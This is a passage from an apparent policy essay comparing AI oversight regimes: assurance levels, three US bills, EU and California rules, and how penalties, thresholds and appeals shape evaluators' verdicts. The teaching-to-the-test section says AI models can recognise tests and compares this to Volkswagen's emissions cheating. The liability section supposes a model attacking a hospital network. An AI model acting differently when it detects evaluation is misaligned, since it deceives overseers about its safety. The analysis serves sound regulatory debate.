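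The level measures how strong the evidence is, not how safe the model is. An auditor could reach a failing verdict at AAL-1 or a passing one at AAL-3. If every verdict came with its level, readers would have less reason to mistake a few days of testing for months of inspection. A company would still have an incentive to buy the cheapest level and advertise only the pass, so the scale needs a rule setting the required level.

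### Three bills in Congress

All three federal bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains how they differ.

| Bill | Who evaluates the model | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
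| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Whether to block a dangerous model, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators based inside the companies | What the safety standards are, and whether to block a model |

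Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. That version included independent audits and incident reports, and its sponsors wanted uniform national rules to avoid what they called a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original, has not formally joined it. Without binding standards, the regulator would have to justify each decision to block a model separately.

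Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make AI companies wait for approval before releasing a model, whereas now they release one unless somebody stops them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he called for independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could require every company to have them. The bill's effect would depend heavily on who picks the verification organisation.

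Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, and they finished it by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. A formal licensing law would be an improvement if it made the criteria public, because outsiders cannot check a verdict against a secret standard.

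Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the act, officials would test models before companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of the company's research. A finding like Anthropic's in November, that it had met its threshold for automated research, could lead to a binding limit.

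The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability could make an evaluator's warning matter even if nobody blocks the release. If a company launched a model after an evaluator had called its safeguards inadequate, and the model then attacked a hospital's network, the hospital could sue and use the warning as evidence. The risk of such a lawsuit would give the company good reason to heed the warning, but also a reason to avoid asking for written opinions, so liability works better alongside a compulsory assessment. Liability also offers little protection against the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

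Most of the SAFE AI Act, including its standards, would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately. The secretary might therefore be able to stop a model before the government had decided what a model must do to pass. The June directive had the same problem.

None of the three is close to becoming law. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed federal legislation, although the accord he signed says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

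### An objection one week before launch

Suppose an independent evaluator tells a company that the safeguards on its new model are inadequate. The launch is a week away, and the company's own safety team disagrees.

In California, the company can launch on time. The attorney general would have a case if the model had broken a clear rule in the framework, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that may get past the filters. If the framework only requires safeguards that the company considers sufficient, the company has followed it. If the evaluator's work was part of the company's risk assessment, the company must summarise the results when it launches, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risk. So the public might learn of the objection on 8 March, in the company's words and too late to affect the launch.

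In the EU, a company that has signed the Code must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it should take the evaluator's finding into account. If it still decides to launch, it sends the AI Office a report on the model that includes the outside evaluation. The report is normally due by the launch, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days, so officials might not have the full text until the end of March. They could then question the company, test the model and eventually order a recall, but millions of people would probably already be using the model.

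Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not launch on 8 March without approval. It would have to strengthen the safeguards or persuade the regulator that the evaluator was wrong. If the argument took three months, the model would stay unreleased throughout.

For the same evaluator's finding, the law determines who is hurt by delay. In California and the EU, the company benefits from a slow process because it can sell the model in the meantime. Under a licensing law, the company can't sell the model until it is approved, so it has a strong reason to raise problems early and give evaluators enough time. That incentive is the best argument for requiring approval before release, but the best argument against it is that a regulator can keep a safe model off the market just by being slow.

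Under the accord, the company could launch on 8 March and show the finding to its board committee afterwards.

### Whether fixed lines encourage teaching to the test

If the law sets a threshold for failing, companies will aim to pass narrowly. They may train a model on questions like those in the test without making it much safer. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. AI models can already recognise many tests without being programmed to.

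But a regulator can publish the threshold for failing without revealing the questions. Learner drivers know which mistakes would make them fail, even though they don't know the route. An AI regulator could publish the rate of dangerous answers it will accept and have evaluators write new questions for each model, much as OpenAI did for one of Astra's hacking tests. European regulators added tests on real roads for cars. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor models in ordinary use and reopen a verdict if they behave worse than they did in the test.

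A poorly chosen threshold is harder to fix. xAI's limit on dishonesty was precise and public but had little to do with catastrophic risk. If a legislature wrote such a number into a statute, it might stay there for years after advances in models had made it meaningless. The legislature would do better to specify who sets the threshold and how often they must review it, and let them choose the number.

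### Why harsh penalties can produce fewer failing verdicts

An assessor who knows that a failing verdict will destroy a product may hesitate to give one. Suppose the assessor puts the chance that the safeguards are inadequate at *p*. Stopping an unsafe model brings a benefit *B*, and stopping a safe one does harm *C*. A failing verdict is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

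If failing a faulty model does 4 units of good and wrongly delaying a sound one does 1 unit of harm, an evaluator whose failing verdict leads only to a short delay should fail the model whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 20%. If the verdict instead leads to an indefinite ban, and wrongly banning a sound model does 16 units of harm, the chance has to be above 80%. An evaluator who was 60% sure of a serious fault would fail the model under the first rule and pass it under the second. A law that makes the consequences of failure more severe can therefore make failing verdicts rarer without making any model safer.

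Graduated consequences avoid this problem. Modest doubt about a system's safety could lead to more testing, stronger doubt to a limited release for trusted customers, and near-certainty that it is unsafe to a ban. Lawmakers could tie these steps to Brundage's levels, so that a failing verdict at AAL-1 leads to a deeper audit and one at AAL-2 delays the release. The EU already has some of this flexibility, because the Commission can discuss a problem with the company and make the company's promises binding before ordering a recall.

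The early steps still have to happen reliably. Otherwise companies with minor faults, like the Gujarat factories that were only slightly over the limit, will have little reason to fix them.

Penalties also discourage companies from disclosing problems or making clear promises. Under SB 53, a company can break the law by missing a strict numerical limit it has published, so it is safer to promise good judgement, which is almost impossible to prove it violated. xAI removed its two numerical limits six months after the law took effect. Nothing shows that the law was the reason, but a lawyer could have recommended the change to reduce legal risk. Lawmakers could remove the incentive to be vague by requiring every large developer to state measurable limits, as the EU's Code does.

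In American aviation, pilots who report an accidental violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly treat companies leniently if they promptly report a failed test and severely if they hide one. The leniency should not cover releasing the model unchanged.

### How officials could abuse a power to block

The June directive is a warning that an official who can stop a release can use that power to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor. A licensing law might make this easier to hide, because a regulator could hold up a release without making a decision it would have to explain. Officials could also be lenient with a company they liked.

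Publishing reasons would help with both kinds of favouritism. If the regulator had to explain every approval and refusal against the same criteria, with dangerous details removed, outsiders could see whether it had treated similar models differently, which they could not do for Fable 5.

Emergency powers need a time limit as well. American federal judges can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless they extend it for good cause. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department would have had to justify its restrictions on Anthropic by 26 June, four days before it lifted them. A deadline for ordinary decisions is harder to design. If a model is approved automatically when time runs out, the company gains from overloading the regulator with paperwork, and if it is refused automatically, officials gain from doing nothing. A limited release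 to vetted customers would be a reasonable default, because neither side would get everything it wanted by waiting.

Companies can normally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that law, which is another reason to regulate unsafe models under a statute written for the purpose. But courts are slow, and a developer may replace its best model within months. A small panel of technical and legal experts, independent of the regulator and required to rule within a few weeks, would give the company a usable appeal. The panel should hear the evaluator too, because companies will appeal against failing verdicts, but nobody has a similar motive to appeal against a mistaken pass.
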